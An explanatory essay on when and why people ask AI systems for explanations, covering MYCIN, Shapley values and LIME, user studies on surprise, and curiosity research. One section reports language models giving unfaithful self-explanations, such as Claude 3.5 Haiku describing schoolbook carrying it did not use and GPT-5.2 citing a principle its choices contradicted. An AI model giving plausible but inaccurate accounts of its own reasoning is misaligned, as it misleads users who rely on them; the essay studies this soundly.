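# Why people ask for more explanation when an AI recommendation looks wrong or surprising, and how to offer explanation on request

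## What does it mean to ask a system for an explanation?

In the study of AI systems, an explanation is information that helps a person understand why a system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. Programmers have built explanations into advice-giving software since the 1970s, when the advice concerned infections and antibiotics, and they now build them into tools that suggest films, estimate prices and read scans. Here, "recommendation" means any such advice. People seldom want the reasons behind every recommendation. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed studies that mostly dealt with expert systems, which are programs that encode a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field. They list perceiving an anomaly, wanting to learn and needing a specific piece of knowledge among the reasons users seek an explanation.

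Suppose a homeowner enters a house's details into an online valuation tool and gets back 420,000. The owner had expected 500,000, because a similar house down the road sold for that in the spring. The 420,000 is the tool's output, and its mismatch with the 500,000 is an expectation violation. If the owner then clicks a link labelled "Why this price?" or types the question into a chat box, that action is an explanation request.

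The click alone doesn't show which kind of explanation the owner wants. A local explanation would be about this house, for example that its position on a main road and its old boiler lowered the estimate by about 60,000. A global explanation would be about the tool, for example that it estimates from recent sales in the district and gives the most weight to floor area. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, treat these as different information, but add that knowing how a system works in general may help a user make sense of its individual decisions. An owner who learns that the tool has no data on interiors can probably tell why the new kitchen didn't count. The same technique can often provide both kinds of explanation. Bachmann, who used machine learning to study what drives rents in Germany,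 describes methods that do this.

Some replies look like explanations but aren't. Mueller and colleagues give the example of an appeal to authority, where a system's makers justify its output by pointing to the eminent physicians who contributed to it. A valuation site does much the same when it prints "our estimates draw on two million sales" under the price. That may well be true, and it may persuade the owner, but it doesn't explain the missing 80,000.

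Explanations also differ in when they arrive. Feedforward explanation comes before the tool shows any price and gives general guidance, for instance that houses on main roads usually sell for less. Feedback explanation comes after the price and gives reasons for it. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, took these terms from theories of how people learn and used them to classify the explanations that expert systems of the time offered. In a 1993 doctoral thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal gave 80 novices and experts a financial analysis program and found that they used feedback explanations significantly more than feedforward ones. The homeowner is in a similar position, since there is nothing to object to until the 420,000 appears.

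Explanations also differ in who triggers them. A fixed explanation appears in the same form with every output, while an on-demand explanation appears only when the user requests it. The program that started research on computer explanations provided them almost entirely on request.

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN advised physicians on which organism was probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its medical judgement came from IF-THEN rules that its builders had obtained from specialists. For example, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of the standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN attached a number to each such conclusion to express its strength, in this case 0.8. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It found the rules whose THEN parts bore on that goal and tried to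 establish their IF parts, which became new goals. When it needed a fact that the physician could supply, it printed a question.

The commands began as a debugging aid. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the rule the program was considering, written in the programming language LISP. The group saw that an English version would partly justify the question on the screen to a physician, and built a translator. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, gave the program a running record of its goals and rules (the "history tree"), and added HOW. Almost ten years after the first version, the group surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation program they would accept.

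*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session that shows the commands in use. When MYCIN asked its fifteenth question, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician typed WHY instead of answering. The program restated this request in full to show its interpretation. It then displayed its current goal, to determine the category of the organism, and the rule it was trying. The display separated the conditions that already held (the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) from the one not yet known. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, the rule gave strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

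When the physician typed WHY again, the program moved up one goal and displayed a second rule, which used the category to help determine the organism's identity. By repeating the command, a user could reach the topmost goal of the consultation.

HOW traced a conclusion back to its grounds. Each line of the display was numbered, so the physician could type HOW 1.3 to see the basis for the statement about oxygen. The reply cited Rule 27 and the strength of the evidence that rule had contributed. For HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, the reply was "You said so", with the number of the question where the physician had entered the result. This helps anyone looking for a mistake, because the chain of reasons ends at a fact the user can check. If MYCIN had valued houses, an owner might have traced a valuation of 420,000 back to a floor area of 95 square metres and spotted a typing error.

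Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that WHY meant only "Why do you want this information?" Physicians typed it in response to one of the program's questions, whereas the homeowner's "why" is about an answer. MYCIN had a separate facility for complaints about answers, which accepted questions in ordinary English. When a user asked why the program had ruled out streptococcus, the facility named the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and, on a further request, explained that the rule had failed because the organism was not round. This is about as close as MYCIN came to answering a question like "why not 500,000?"

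Clancey's larger complaint was that the rules did not include their own justification. One rule forbade tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Nobody had put that reason into the rule base, so a user could not get it by repeatedly asking WHY. Sometimes the program's behavior had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended only on when people had entered them, and this order often determined which question it asked first. It took up alcoholism before steroids, for example, only because of that order.

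### Reasons for a system that nobody wrote rules for

Mueller and colleagues describe how work on explaining AI dwindled for roughly two decades from the early 1990s, as expert systems fell out of favour. Machine learning revived that work and changed the problem. A developer of a modern valuation tool gives a learning algorithm many past sales, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates are close to the real prices. No one wrote a rule about main roads, so the tool cannot print one as an explanation. Mueller and colleagues observe that even the plain restatements that critics found inadequate in the early 1980s may be hard to produce for such systems. A second procedure has to reconstruct the reasons for an estimate.

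A textbook chapter, *Shapley Values*, applies one such procedure to a case much like the homeowner's. A model prices a flat at €300,000, while its average prediction for all flats is €310,000. The method divides the difference of −€10,000 among the flat's features: the park nearby contributes +€30,000, the area of 50 square metres +€10,000, the second floor nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. To find the effect of the cat ban, the procedure keeps some of the flat's other features, fills in the rest from another flat drawn at random, and runs the model with and without the ban. In one such trial, the model predicts €310,000 with the ban and €320,000 without it, a difference of −€10,000. The procedure repeats this for all eight combinations of the other three features, using many random flats, and averages the results to get the ban's contribution.

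The method always explains a distance from some reference point, usually the average. If the homeowner's tool gives an average of 450,000, the contributions on the screen will add up to −30,000, but the owner is puzzled by a gap of 80,000. The chapter notes that the comparison can also be with a smaller group or a single case, so a tool could measure the house against the one down the road, but somebody has to build it that way. A subtler problem arises when features are correlated, as floor area and number of bedrooms are. Filling in values at random then creates homes that could not exist, and the contributions depend partly on the prices the model gives them.

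LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It would generate many slight variations on the house, record the tool's price for each, and find a short weighted sum that roughly reproduces those prices. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of the field, describes the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity, meaning how closely the simple model tracks the original. In the experiments of *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's simple models had a median R² of about 0.545, which means the typical one reproduced little more than half of the variation in the original model's outputs near the case. One in five reproduced less than half. The owner could not tell from the list of reasons how close the fit was.

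This is the difference between plausibility and faithfulness, a distinction that *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) adopts from earlier work. A plausible explanation seems reasonable to a human reader, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. MYCIN's replies, however shallow, were more or less automatically faithful because the program displayed the rule it was running. A reconstructed reason can be plausible without being faithful. For example, an old boiler is a believable reason for a low price even if it didn't affect the price, and an owner who believes it may stop looking for the error.

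A chatbot user can type "why?" and get a fluent answer, but that answer is another output of the same model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Yet when a user asked how it had arrived at 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that kind of guidance.

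Later evidence is more favourable to these self-explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, counting an explanation as faithful if it helped an observer predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. If the tool's explanation for a low price is that the house is on a main road, a reader should be able to guess that the same house on a quiet street would get a higher price. The observers, which were themselves language models, predicted each model's answers first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap between the observers' unaided accuracy and a perfect score. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those other models were stronger. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the self-explanations led every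 observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car continue straight ahead by a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

The evidence is mixed on whether bigger models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether the edits a model proposes change its prediction, and finds that faithfulness rises by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues find a similar rise in one family of open models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests suit language models badly, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input. Still, it seems right for a homeowner to care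 about whether an explanation helps predict the next case. By that measure, a chatbot's reasons are useful but occasionally misleading.

### The same reasons for everyone, or more for those who ask

However a designer obtains the reasons, they must still choose how to present them. A valuation site can show a panel under every price with, for example, the five features that most affected the estimate. Both the owner of the 420,000 house and a buyer who finds the figure unremarkable and scrolls past will see it. Alternatively, the site can show the price with a "Why?" link and let the owner open as much detail as seems worthwhile: first the main reasons, then the sales the tool used for comparison, then the data it holds on the house, such as the number of bedrooms. This is a layered explanation, and designers call the method progressive disclosure. MYCIN's repeated WHY was an early form of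 it.

Researchers have often assumed one of these arrangements without arguing for it. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, drew on 222 papers and found that work on "explainability" tends to assume that the system informs users, while work on "intelligibility" assumes that users actively inquire. Gregor and Benbasat recommend showing explanations automatically if they don't get in the way, and otherwise putting them behind hypertext links. The panel gives every visitor a little more to read, and its designer has to guess what they will want to know. The link adds almost no reading until someone clicks on it, but it doesn't help an owner who takes 420,000 at face value and sells.

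## Do people ask more often when an output surprises them?

An owner who expected 500,000 has a reason to click "Why?" when the tool estimates 420,000, while an owner who takes the estimate at face value has none. In the terms of Gregor and Benbasat's 1999 review, the first owner perceives an anomaly, meaning an output that strikes the user as odd, inconsistent or wrong. The owner can perceive an anomaly even if 420,000 is a sound estimate and 500,000 was wishful thinking. An owner can also miss a large mistake, because if the house is really worth 500,000 but its owner also expected 420,000, the estimate won't look odd.

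The other reasons on Gregor and Benbasat's list, wanting to learn and needing a specific fact, don't depend on surprise. They also concluded that people won't use an explanation if it takes too much effort to get, so on their view an anomaly makes a request more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

The claim that surprise makes people ask can rest on the share of requests that come from surprised people or on how often surprised people ask compared with others, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a site values 1,000 houses in a week, and 200 of the valuations surprise the owners. Fifty owners click "Why this price?", and 40 of them are surprised. Surprised owners then made 80 per cent of the requests, but only 20 per cent of surprised owners asked. That is still 16 times the rate among the other owners, of whom 10 in 800, or just over 1 per cent, asked. A researcher who studies only the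 requests can find the 80 per cent figure, but the other figures require some record of the people who didn't ask, which is harder to get.

### Requests to a financial analysis program

The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory study, Mao and Benbasat's *The Use of Explanations in Knowledge-Based Systems* (2000). Participants thought aloud while using an expert system for financial analysis, a method that lets researchers see what was on users' minds when they asked for an explanation. Participants turned to explanations when they had trouble understanding something, and the trouble came from various types of perceived anomalies in the program's output. An anomaly can be more than a suspected mistake. A user encounters one when the program calls a company's accounts weak after the user has read them as healthy, and plausibly also when the advice rests on a ratio the user has never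 heard of.

Mao's 1995 dissertation, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, probably describes the same experiment, and it gives more detail about the design. In the study, 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a realistic financial analysis problem. The program had two versions containing the same information. One presented its explanations as ordinary text, while the other used hypertext, which made it easier to reach "deep" explanations, meaning the knowledge of the field behind a piece of advice. The computer logged the number, type and context of the explanations each person requested.

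Both professionals and students requested significantly more deep explanations from the hypertext version. The two versions held the same information, so the difference must come from how easy it was to ask. This makes request counts harder to use as a measure of surprise, because the same odd conclusion can produce many requests in one interface and few in another.

The logs also show that an odd conclusion was not the only reason people asked. In the hypertext group, about 37 per cent of requests for deep explanations came while the user was making a judgement. The rest were made in the abstract and look more like study than puzzlement over a particular output, though people can puzzle over a concept in the abstract too. In the think-aloud records, deep explanations made the advice easier to understand, especially where it involved unfamiliar concepts, so not understanding the advice was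 probably as real a reason to ask as doubting it.

Professionals and novices asked for different types of explanation. The program offered three: roughly, a How explanation traced the steps to a conclusion, a Why explanation justified it, and a Strategic explanation set out the overall plan of the analysis. How requests made up a much larger share of requests among professionals than among novices, while Why and Strategic requests made up a smaller share. This is probably because an experienced analyst already knows why a ratio matters and wants to see how the program got from the ratio to its conclusion, whereas a student needs the background first. If so, the two groups may be reacting to different anomalies in the same output.

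It is less clear whether expertise affects how much people ask. Mao and Benbasat report differences in both how much and how people used explanations. Dhaliwal, using a similar program, found that expertise changed the types of explanation people used but not the proportion.

These records are valuable because they show what people did as they did it, but they have limits. Mao and Benbasat call their research exploratory. Having to talk constantly may make people notice small puzzles they would otherwise ignore. The analysis also starts from the requests and works back to their causes, so it bears on the 80 per cent in the valuation site example, not the 20. The program dates from the 1990s, when users picked from a few set types of explanation.

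### The same question with and without a surprise

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked people about agreement and disagreement in the same interview. In 2019 they recruited 32 people in the Vancouver area through posters in places like libraries and community centres. The participants were aged 19 to 73, had jobs ranging from construction to law, and had no technical background in AI. The interviewers used short illustrated stories about four uses of AI: pricing a house to sell, predicting one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and studying birds for an exam.

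For each situation in a story, the interviewer asked whether the participant would accept the AI's help, whether they needed it to explain its decision and, if so, what they wanted to know. The interviewer showed them cards with sample explanations only after these questions. This order matters because people who have just seen sample explanations tend to say they need them.

The house and diabetes stories had both expected and unexpected versions. The AI's price either matched the seller's own estimate or didn't. The predicted diabetes risk was low or high, for a healthy person with no family history or for someone whose family had the disease. The car and bird stories had only a surprising version, such as a car that sometimes drives much more slowly than its owner expects. So only two tasks compare expected and unexpected predictions, although the wish for reasons after a surprise came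 up in all four.

When the prediction clashed with their expectations, most participants said they would question the AI, and the majority wanted an explanation. They hoped to learn why the AI's estimate differed from theirs so that they could either reject the prediction or revise their view. One participant felt torn between a personal belief and the AI's answer, and wanted to work through the explanations before believing the answer. Another said that if the AI reported high certainty, they would want to know why their own estimate was wrong. A minority would not have asked, either because they were sure enough of their own judgement to lose trust in the AI or because they preferred a second opinion from a person.

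Participants were less interested in an explanation when the prediction matched their expectations. One described the motive for checking an explanation as "not as strong" as when they disagreed with the prediction. Some would have accepted the prediction without knowing how it was made, and one didn't want to waste time on the reasons. A few still wanted the reasons for other purposes, such as a house seller who wanted a list of points to put to a buyer who complained about the price.

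Surprise and disappointment usually occur together, but two participants' answers about diabetes help to separate them. One participant imagined having diabetes in the family and getting a predicted risk of 80 per cent. This was bad news but not surprising, and it made the software seem more credible. The participant still wanted to know which parts of the health record had mattered most, so as to change something. Another participant imagined the same family history with a predicted risk of only 10 per cent. This was good news, but the participant wanted to compare the prediction with other people's to see why it was so low. Two people can't establish how common either reaction is, but they do show that surprise or bad news can prompt a question on its own.

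The homeowner's price of 420,000 is both unexpected and unwelcome, so either could have prompted a click on "Why this price?" An owner who expected 500,000 and got 580,000 would be off by the same amount but probably pleased. Knowing how often such owners click would help separate the two explanations.

Two coders labelled what people said in the interviews. They agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), then clarified their categories and reached 0.88 on two further transcripts. But the main text describes the groups only as "most", "some" and "a few", and the quantitative results are in a supplement. With a sample of 32, this is enough to show the direction of an effect but not its size. The researchers also chose tasks in which a wrong decision would have serious consequences. Even then, some people didn't want reasons if they agreed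 with the AI. The result is weaker evidence about low-stakes recommendations, such as film suggestions.

### Strange posts on Facebook

The same pattern appears on social media, where a wrong recommendation does little harm. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who spent at least two hours a day on Facebook. Most were students, 21 were men, and all but three were 30 or younger. The interviews probably took place around November 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, because the paper gives that month as the access date for some of the web pages it cites.

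Participants mostly wanted an explanation when they came across unfamiliar content, especially when a suggestion didn't match what they expected. One used Facebook mainly for its groups and wanted to know why posts they had never searched for appeared on the home page. Another had watched one slightly adult clip, then received many similar videos, and wanted Facebook to account for them. Participants found such suggestions especially uncomfortable in front of friends and family.

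Some of the surprises came from recommendations that were, if anything, too good. One participant could understand seeing advertisements for products they had looked up on Facebook itself, but not for things they had only talked about with a friend or perhaps searched for on Google. Those advertisements violated the participant's expectations too, though they weren't mistakes. A person who asks "why?" here wants to know how Facebook found out, not whether the advertisement is correct. A valuation tool would cause similar surprise if it mentioned a new bathroom that the owner had never told it about.

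Surprise was not the only reason interview participants wanted explanations. They also wanted reasons for boring advertisements that kept coming back, which by the tenth appearance are irritating but not surprising. Worry about personal data led them to want explanations for familiar recommendations too. They disagreed about timing, with one wanting an immediate explanation with every advertisement and another suggesting that Facebook ask for permission first. Haque and colleagues still conclude that unfamiliar content is the main trigger, and their quotations support this, but unfamiliar, irrelevant and annoying posts overlap so much in these accounts that it's hard to say how much of the demand comes from surprise alone.

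### Cars that brake and diagnoses that change

Driving is a natural place to study whether surprise leads people to ask for explanations, because a car that brakes for no visible reason is harder to ignore than an odd advertisement. In *I'd like an Explanation for That!*, Wiegand, Eiband and colleagues (2020) explored how people react when an autonomous car drives unexpectedly. In a master's thesis, Brandebusemeyer analysed data from 37 passengers of an automated vehicle that braked abruptly and took an unexpected detour on the return journey. Eighteen received only an error notice, and the other 19 also received information about what was going on, during the event or shortly after it.

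Measurements of the passengers' hearts and skin showed a physical reaction to these events, especially to the braking. The thesis was meant to determine what information passengers need, but the vehicle controlled who got it, so the design can't show who would have asked. The measurements do provide evidence of the surprise itself. Someone who reads in a storyboard that a car has slowed down may well say they would like to know why, but they probably don't have the physical reaction the passengers had.

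Gröber, Fassl and colleagues (2021) surveyed 60 people online for *Investigating Car Drivers' Information Demand after Safety and Security Critical Incidents*. They used imagined incidents because real ones would be unethical. Every participant considered two malfunctions. In one, a car on autopilot ran into construction barrels while the driver was answering a text message. This scenario included a 22-second video of a real collision. In the other, the car failed to unlock at the first press of the key. Depending on the participant's group, the car reported a hacker as the cause, reported a technical fault or reported nothing.

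Participants wanted a basic set of information after both incidents, plus further information that depended on the cause. They wanted an explanation even when a key just needed a second press. But every version of the survey included a malfunction, so there is no uneventful drive for comparison. The survey therefore can't show how much of the demand came from the malfunction and how much people would have expressed anyway when asked in a questionnaire.

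Danger may also explain some of the demand for explanation after the crash that looks like an effect of surprise. In 2009 Lim and Dey studied what people want explained about context-aware applications, programs that adapt to what they detect about a user's situation. According to a summary by Gröber and colleagues, the first experiment asked people online about the behaviour of four such applications, and the second tested whether people became more satisfied when they got the type of information they had asked for. Users in critical situations wanted any information they could get and were hardly ever satisfied with it, so high stakes can raise demand for every kind of explanation. The Facebook interviews help separate surprise from danger because people wanted reasons for a strange post even though little was at stake.

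*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reviews four decades of research and concludes that explanations are often unnecessary but become useful after a trigger, such as surprise or a violation of expectation. It describes 2020 work by co-author Lamia Alam on a simulated medical diagnostic system, whose explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing.

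Alam's result concerns what explanations did for people, not when people ask for them. But if reasons matter to a user mainly when a diagnosis changes or goes wrong, those are also the moments when asking is worth the trouble. A diagnosis that changes from one disease to another is a fairly clear example of an output that departs from what the user expected.

### Wanting an explanation and clicking for one

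Apart from the financial analysis programs, nearly all of this evidence on requests is what people said they would want. In an interview, the researcher raises the subject of explanations, and the person only has to say whether they would like one. In ordinary use, the person has to find the link, interrupt what they are doing and read the explanation. Mao's comparison of running text with hypertext shows that a change in effort alone can alter the number of requests, so the interviews probably overstate how often people would ask. Some of the Facebook users saw this problem themselves and told Haque and colleagues that they couldn't say how they would react to explained recommendations, because they had never used a system that offered them.

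Chatbots make it easier to ask for an explanation. In all the settings above, the user has to seek out the explanation separately, or a car or website shows it automatically. Someone who receives a valuation from a chatbot can type "why so low?" in the same box they use for everything else. If easier access raises the number of requests, as it did in the 1990s, people should ask chatbots for reasons more often than they asked expert systems, whether or not the answer surprised them. Surprise could then account for a smaller share of requests even if surprised people asked more often than before. Interviews about imagined predictions can't show whether this happens, and neither can logs from a program with three types of explanation.

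The difference between agreement and disagreement may be more reliable than the overall level of interest in explanations. People who overstate their interest would presumably do so for expected predictions too, yet Jin and colleagues' participants were less interested in explanations of those. The contrast could still be partly an effect of the method. A story in which the AI contradicts the participant, unlike one in which it agrees, suggests that something needs explaining, and participants who want to be helpful will respond to that hint.

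The counts from the 1990s are the remaining check on the interviews, and they agree only in part. Dhaliwal's participants used few explanations when they strongly agreed with the program, as the interviews would suggest, but they also used few when they strongly disagreed.

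## Is the motive curiosity or checking for errors?

Dhaliwal's result for strong disagreement makes more sense if some people open an explanation to check whether the advice is wrong than if surprise simply makes them curious. Someone who is already sure the advice is wrong has no reason to check.

A homeowner who sees a valuation of 420,000 and clicks "Why this price?" could be curious or checking for errors. Explanation-seeking curiosity is the wish to know why or how something is so, such as how the tool could value the house 80,000 below the one down the road. Error checking is reading an explanation to find out whether the output is mistaken. Jin and colleagues' interviewees mostly described error checking, since they hoped to decide whether to reject the AI's prediction or revise their own. Psychologists have studied curiosity in more detail, usually without AI.

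### Surprise and expected learning

The usual measure of surprise comes from information theory and depends only on how likely the output seemed beforehand:

surprise = −log₂ p(output)

Surprise is measured in bits, and it rises by one bit each time the probability the user gave the output halves. An output the user thought 90 per cent likely has a surprise of about 0.15 bits. If the owner thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a price as low as 420,000, such a price has a surprise of about 3.3 bits.

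This measure doesn't account for whether there is anything to explain. Ten songs on shuffle can play in 3,628,800 equally likely orders, so any one order has a surprise of about 22 bits, more than six times that of the low price. Yet listeners don't wonder why the songs came in that order, because they know the player chose it at random and there is nothing more to learn.

Expected information gain, which Oaksford and Chater formalised in 1994, measures what is missing here. It is the amount by which a person can expect an answer to reduce their uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is the average surprise over all the possibilities a person is considering. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and one bit for someone torn between two equally likely possibilities. Then:

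expected information gain = H(now) − Σ p(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the owner thinks the low price is due either to a wrong floor area in the tool or to a fall in local prices, and considers the two equally likely. The owner's uncertainty is then one bit. A panel that displays the floor area would show which reason is right, so its expected information gain is one bit. A panel that names the right reason four times in five would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.28 bits. The line "our estimates draw on two million sales" would appear in either case, so its gain is zero.

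Surprise can therefore be high when there is nothing to learn and low when there is a lot to learn. For example, an owner who has had a low price from the same tool every spring will expect another one, but may still not know why the prices are low.

Sometimes a strange output matters because it suggests another explanation. If the ten songs played in alphabetical order, the surprise would still be 22 bits, because shuffling is as likely to produce that order as any other. But the listener would suspect that shuffle was off. Even if they had thought beforehand that alphabetical play had only a one in a thousand chance, they should now think it more than 3,600 times as likely as shuffling.

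### What makes people curious about why

Liquin and Lombrozo (2020), in *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity*, tested what makes people want an explanation in three studies with 867 people in total. The first used 40 questions, such as why ice cubes crackle in a drink, from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each of 195 participants read eight questions and rated each one on how curious they were about the reason and on 13 other scales. Some of these scales measured how the fact compared with what the participant already believed, such as how surprising or novel it was. Others measured what the participant expected from the answer, such as whether it would teach them something new or be useful in future. Participants then chose three of their eight questions and read the answers.

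Three forward-looking ratings predicted curiosity best: whether the participant expected to learn something new, whether there was anything to learn from the answer (even for someone who already knew it), and whether the answer would be useful later. Surprise also predicted curiosity when the other ratings were held constant. The backward-looking ratings explained 21 per cent of the variation in curiosity, and adding the forward-looking ones raised this to 51 per cent.

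The ratings were much worse at predicting which answers people chose to read, with corresponding figures of 5 and 9 per cent. Expecting to learn something, being surprised and doubting that one knew the answer each made a difference, but expected usefulness had no clear effect of its own. Part of the drop is probably because everyone had to choose exactly three answers, however many of the eight questions intrigued them. Still, the drop is another reason to be careful about using what people say they want to know to predict what they will open.

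Because somebody had already thought the forum's questions worth asking, Liquin and Lombrozo also wrote 40 questions that people would not normally ask, such as why dogs are a type of canine, for their second study of 187 people. The results were similar. The ratings formed three clusters, which concerned learning about the thing itself, learning that would carry over to other cases, and surprise and novelty. On their own, these explained 20, 18 and 6 per cent of the variation in curiosity.

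Surprise mattered more when the thing to explain was new to the participants. Part of the third study used questions that Reddit users had posted under photographs, such as why only one of two dogs on a snowy hill was on a leash. For these questions, surprise and novelty explained 23 per cent of the variation, more than either of the other clusters. An AI's valuation of a user's house is more like the photographs than the ice cubes, because it is new to the user. Surprise may therefore matter more for AI outputs than the other results suggest.

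Neither of two philosophical ideas about what needs explaining predicted greater curiosity in these studies. Grimm proposes that something needs explaining when a person can easily imagine it having been otherwise, while Wong and Yudell propose that it needs explaining when it doesn't fit a person's picture of the world. Ratings of how easily people could imagine an alternative did not predict curiosity, and ratings of poor fit predicted slightly less curiosity once the other ratings were held constant. Liquin and Lombrozo partly attribute these results to having measured each idea with only one question. Doubt may also help explain the result for poor fit, since someone who doubts that ice cubes crackle is unlikely to wonder why they do. Similarly, an owner who thinks 420,000 is nonsense may care more about whether it is wrong than about how the tool arrived at it.

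In two earlier studies, reported in *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation*, Liquin and Lombrozo asked people to rate how much a question "demands an explanation". These ratings predicted which answers people chose to read. They were higher when people expected the answer to be useful and to require an expert, and they did not simply track curiosity. This distinction seems right for the more serious uses of AI. A patient may feel that a diagnosis demands an explanation without being at all curious about how the software works.

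Liquin and Lombrozo (2024), in *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, argue that surprise, novelty and uncertainty are imperfect signs that there is something useful to learn. This would explain why surprise matters even if people mainly want to learn something useful. In their example, a neighbour's unfamiliar flag is no longer new on the second day, but a passer-by who forgot to look it up is as uncertain about it as before. They also cite Dubey and Griffiths, who found that people are curious mainly about what is likely to be useful, rather than about everything they are uncertain about.

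Surprise is also a poor guide for people who overestimate what they know. Liquin and Lombrozo describe an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil in which people greatly overestimated how well they understood things like zippers and helicopters. Someone who wrongly thinks they understand how a tool sets its prices won't think to ask.

### Rocks, gold and a bandit

All of these results are correlations between ratings made by the same person, and people who feel curious may infer from the feeling that there is something to learn. Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo (2020), in *Quantifying Curiosity*, avoided this problem by calculating how much there was to learn. Their participants watched miners dig in one of two mines and find either gold or rocks. On 30 per cent of digs, a bandit stole the gold and left only rocks. Participants knew this figure but had to work out how good each mine was over 50 digs.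 After each dig, they rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had struck.

The researchers used a statistical model to track what an ideal learner would believe after each dig, and from this they calculated four quantities: surprise, uncertainty about the bandit, uncertainty about how good the mine was, and how much the truth about the bandit would reveal about the mine. They measured surprise as the gap between the result and the expected result. When only two results are possible, this gap is one minus p, the probability of what happened, so it ranks results in the same order as −log₂ p.

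Before any theft, one mine in the first experiment produced gold 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The table is for a participant who has already worked out these rates.

| Result | Chance of this result | Surprise | Chance that the bandit struck | Uncertainty about the bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold from the good mine | 49% | 1.03 bits | 0% | 0 bits |
| Rocks from the good mine | 51% | 0.97 bits | 59% | 0.98 bits |
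| Gold from the poor mine | 21% | 2.25 bits | 0% | 0 bits |
| Rocks from the poor mine | 79% | 0.34 bits | 38% | 0.96 bits |

Gold from the poor mine is the most surprising result, but it shows for certain that the bandit did not strike. Rocks from the poor mine, the least surprising result, leave almost a full bit of uncertainty about whether the bandit struck.

People were mostly more curious when there was more to learn. In the first experiment, with 101 people, surprise explained only 0.1 per cent of the variation in curiosity. In the second, with 99 people, participants were less curious about more surprising results. When the researchers calculated surprise as if participants had ignored the bandit in forming their expectations, it explained 15 per cent of the variation in the first experiment and 8 per cent in the second. How much the truth about the bandit would reveal about the mine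 explained 31 and 22 per cent, and uncertainty about the bandit explained 16 and 27 per cent. All four measures together explained 33 and 31 per cent, hardly more than the last two explained together. Surprise still had a small positive effect when the other measures were held constant.

The quantities overlapped, so Liquin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any one of them causes curiosity. In this task, uncertainty about the bandit also equals the expected information gain from an answer, since the answer would remove all of the uncertainty. The experiments therefore can't show whether people respond to not knowing or to the prospect of finding out. Participants also had no way to find out whether the bandit had struck, so their ratings again measure stated interest.

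The homeowner's situation is much like the game. A strange price may come from a one-off slip, such as a wrong floor area, or it may be a sign that the tool is poor. A price caused by a slip is no evidence against the tool's method, just as rocks left by the bandit are no evidence against the mine. An owner who wants to know which it was is both curious and checking for an error, so clicking for an explanation doesn't by itself reveal the motive.

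### Surprise as difficulty in explaining

Another account of surprise fits the shuffled songs better than the formula does. Foster and Keane (2015), in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, argue that the harder people have to work to explain an event, the more surprising they find it. They ask the reader to imagine walking home and noticing that a wallet is missing, and then to imagine that it is a belt instead. A missing wallet is easy to explain, for example by theft or by leaving it in a shop. The only explanation Foster and Keane eventually found for the belt was airport security, so they expected people to find the missing belt much more surprising.

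In Foster and Keane's *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do* (2013), participants read short stories and rated outcomes with familiar explanations as less surprising than those with less familiar ones. Participants who had to explain the outcome also found it less surprising than those who answered comprehension questions. Across the eight experiments in the later paper, the difficulty of explaining an outcome was the best predictor of how surprising people found it. A hint at the explanation can also reduce surprise. In an earlier study by Maguire and colleagues, readers found a woman's lost wallet less surprising if the story had mentioned that her handbag was open.

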